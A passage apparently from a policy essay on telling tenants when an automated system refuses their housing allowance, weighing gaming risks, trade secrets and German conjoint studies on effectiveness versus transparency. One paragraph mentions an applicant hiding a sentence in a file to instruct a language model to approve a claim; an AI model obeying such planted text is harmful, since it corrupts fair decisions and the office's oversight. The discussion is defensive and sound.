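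Still, the experiments are evidence against the one-word label. It would appear in the same place in every letter, and only the word "rule-based" or "statistical" would distinguish a refusal under a fixed rule from one based on a prediction. A regular reader could easily miss that change. The answers about behaviour would differ by whole sentences, and the office could put them beside the reason for the refusal instead of at the foot of the page. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded phone warnings less and less over three weeks, but that the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. That finding is hard to apply to official letters, because people need to recognise them as genuine.

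The register-only design adds no notices, but only because it doesn't notify the tenant directly. The short notice with details on request is a compromise, but its first line would have the same problem as any other standard sentence.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations often object that disclosure would help people cheat. For a classifier, how much it helps depends on the level of detail. A tenant can't do much with the knowledge that the office compares claims with past ones, but a tenant who learns that the system flags an income jump together with a recent move could delay reporting the move. The technical record therefore creates the greatest risk, while the label and the answers about behaviour create little. The UK government suggests that in such cases organisations describe the tool more broadly, for example by giving the kinds of data it uses, instead of withholding the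 whole record.

Knowing that a system is a language model could help someone manipulate it. An applicant could, for example, add a hidden sentence to the file telling the model to approve the claim. This is a real risk, but secrecy is a poor defence because applicants can guess that an office uses a language model. The UK guidance calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and argues that a tool put at risk by such basic information probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. An office shouldn't let a model decide housing allowance claims if a hidden sentence can get one approved.

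Preventing gaming can also conflict with giving reasons. A tenant can't dispute the "recent move" without knowing that it counted. The office could tell refused applicants which facts mattered in their own cases without publishing every fact that might matter in others, though advisers would eventually work out the list from their clients' letters.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to naming the kind of system. A supplier may have good reason to protect its model's weights or training data, but it reveals little by saying that its product is a language model, which salespeople often advertise. The UK government tells departments to apply commercial exemptions with care, and says that companies selling tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this level of openness. It advises departments to state the requirement when they invite bids, so that suppliers can't later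 call it unexpected.

### What people would give up for a more effective system

Another objection is that the public may not care enough about transparency to justify any of these duties. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies with more than 3,000 participants in Germany. Both used conjoint analysis, a market research method that infers what people value from their choices between whole products. This addresses a weakness of ordinary surveys, in which people can ask for everything without giving anything up.

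Each participant made ten choices between two versions of an algorithm, with the option of having neither. The first study was about software that predicts burglaries to help police decide where to patrol. The versions differed in how many of every 100 burglaries they predicted (5, 10 or 15), how much say the public and other interested groups had, and what they cost each household (6, 12 or 18 euros a year). They also differed in transparency. Either only the software company knew how the algorithm worked, or the police did too, or independent experts had tested it thoroughly.

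People valued transparency, but effectiveness mattered more. The researchers used points of utility to measure how much each feature added to an algorithm's appeal. Predicting one more burglary in every 100 added about 0.15 points. Letting the police see how the algorithm worked added about 0.68, as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries. Compared with an algorithm that predicts 10 burglaries in every 100 and that both the company and the police understand, one that predicts 15 but that only the company understands gains 0.75 points for effectiveness and loses 0.68 for transparency. Under the researchers' statistical model, that difference of about 0.07 means about 52% of people would choose the more effective algorithm.

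The second study, with 2,661 participants, added software that predicts skin cancer and tested much higher success rates. People gave up transparency for a gain of about 4 percentage points when the algorithms caught 5 to 15% of cases, and a little over 6 points when the algorithms caught 85 to 95%. They valued testing by independent experts no more than the basic kind of transparency.

König and colleagues call these effectiveness gains small, which is debatable. Predicting 14.5 burglaries instead of 10 is a 45% increase. Detecting 91% of skin cancers instead of 85% cuts the number missed from 15 in 100 to 9. Many people who care about transparency might reasonably accept less of it for either gain.

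Effectiveness was decisive when people compared versions of an algorithm side by side, but not when they judged whether to accept one at all. *Algorithms in the public sector* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022) studied how far people accepted the same two uses, apparently with the same 2,661 participants. An algorithm's performance affected acceptance much less than trust in the organisation using it and the importance people attached to the problem did.

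In both studies, "transparency" meant that the police or outside experts could examine the algorithm. Neither study covered a right to be told, and no version offered a notice to the people affected. A notice may not involve the same trade-off, because adding three sentences to a refusal letter doesn't make the housing classifier worse at finding suspect claims, unless the sentences help people to cheat. If a law also banned systems that nobody can explain, the office might have to give up some accuracy, and the German results would be more relevant.

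The studies also asked participants to choose as residents who would benefit from fewer burglaries or earlier treatment. König and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose differently if an algorithm had harmed them. A tenant whom the classifier has wrongly refused is in that position, along with perhaps a few hundred others in a city of many thousands. Most residents will never receive a refusal letter, so they could prefer a slightly better fraud detector to a more informative letter.

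Public preference can properly settle some questions about a duty. Voters pay for registers, and they are entitled to a say in how detailed the records should be or whether the money would be better spent on extra caseworkers. Public preference is a weaker guide to what the office owes the person it has refused. Legal systems generally don't make a person's right to reasons depend on whether the majority would give it up for better average results. König and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their findings, arguing that if the public is unlikely to press for accountable algorithms, firm rules become more important and also harder to introduce.
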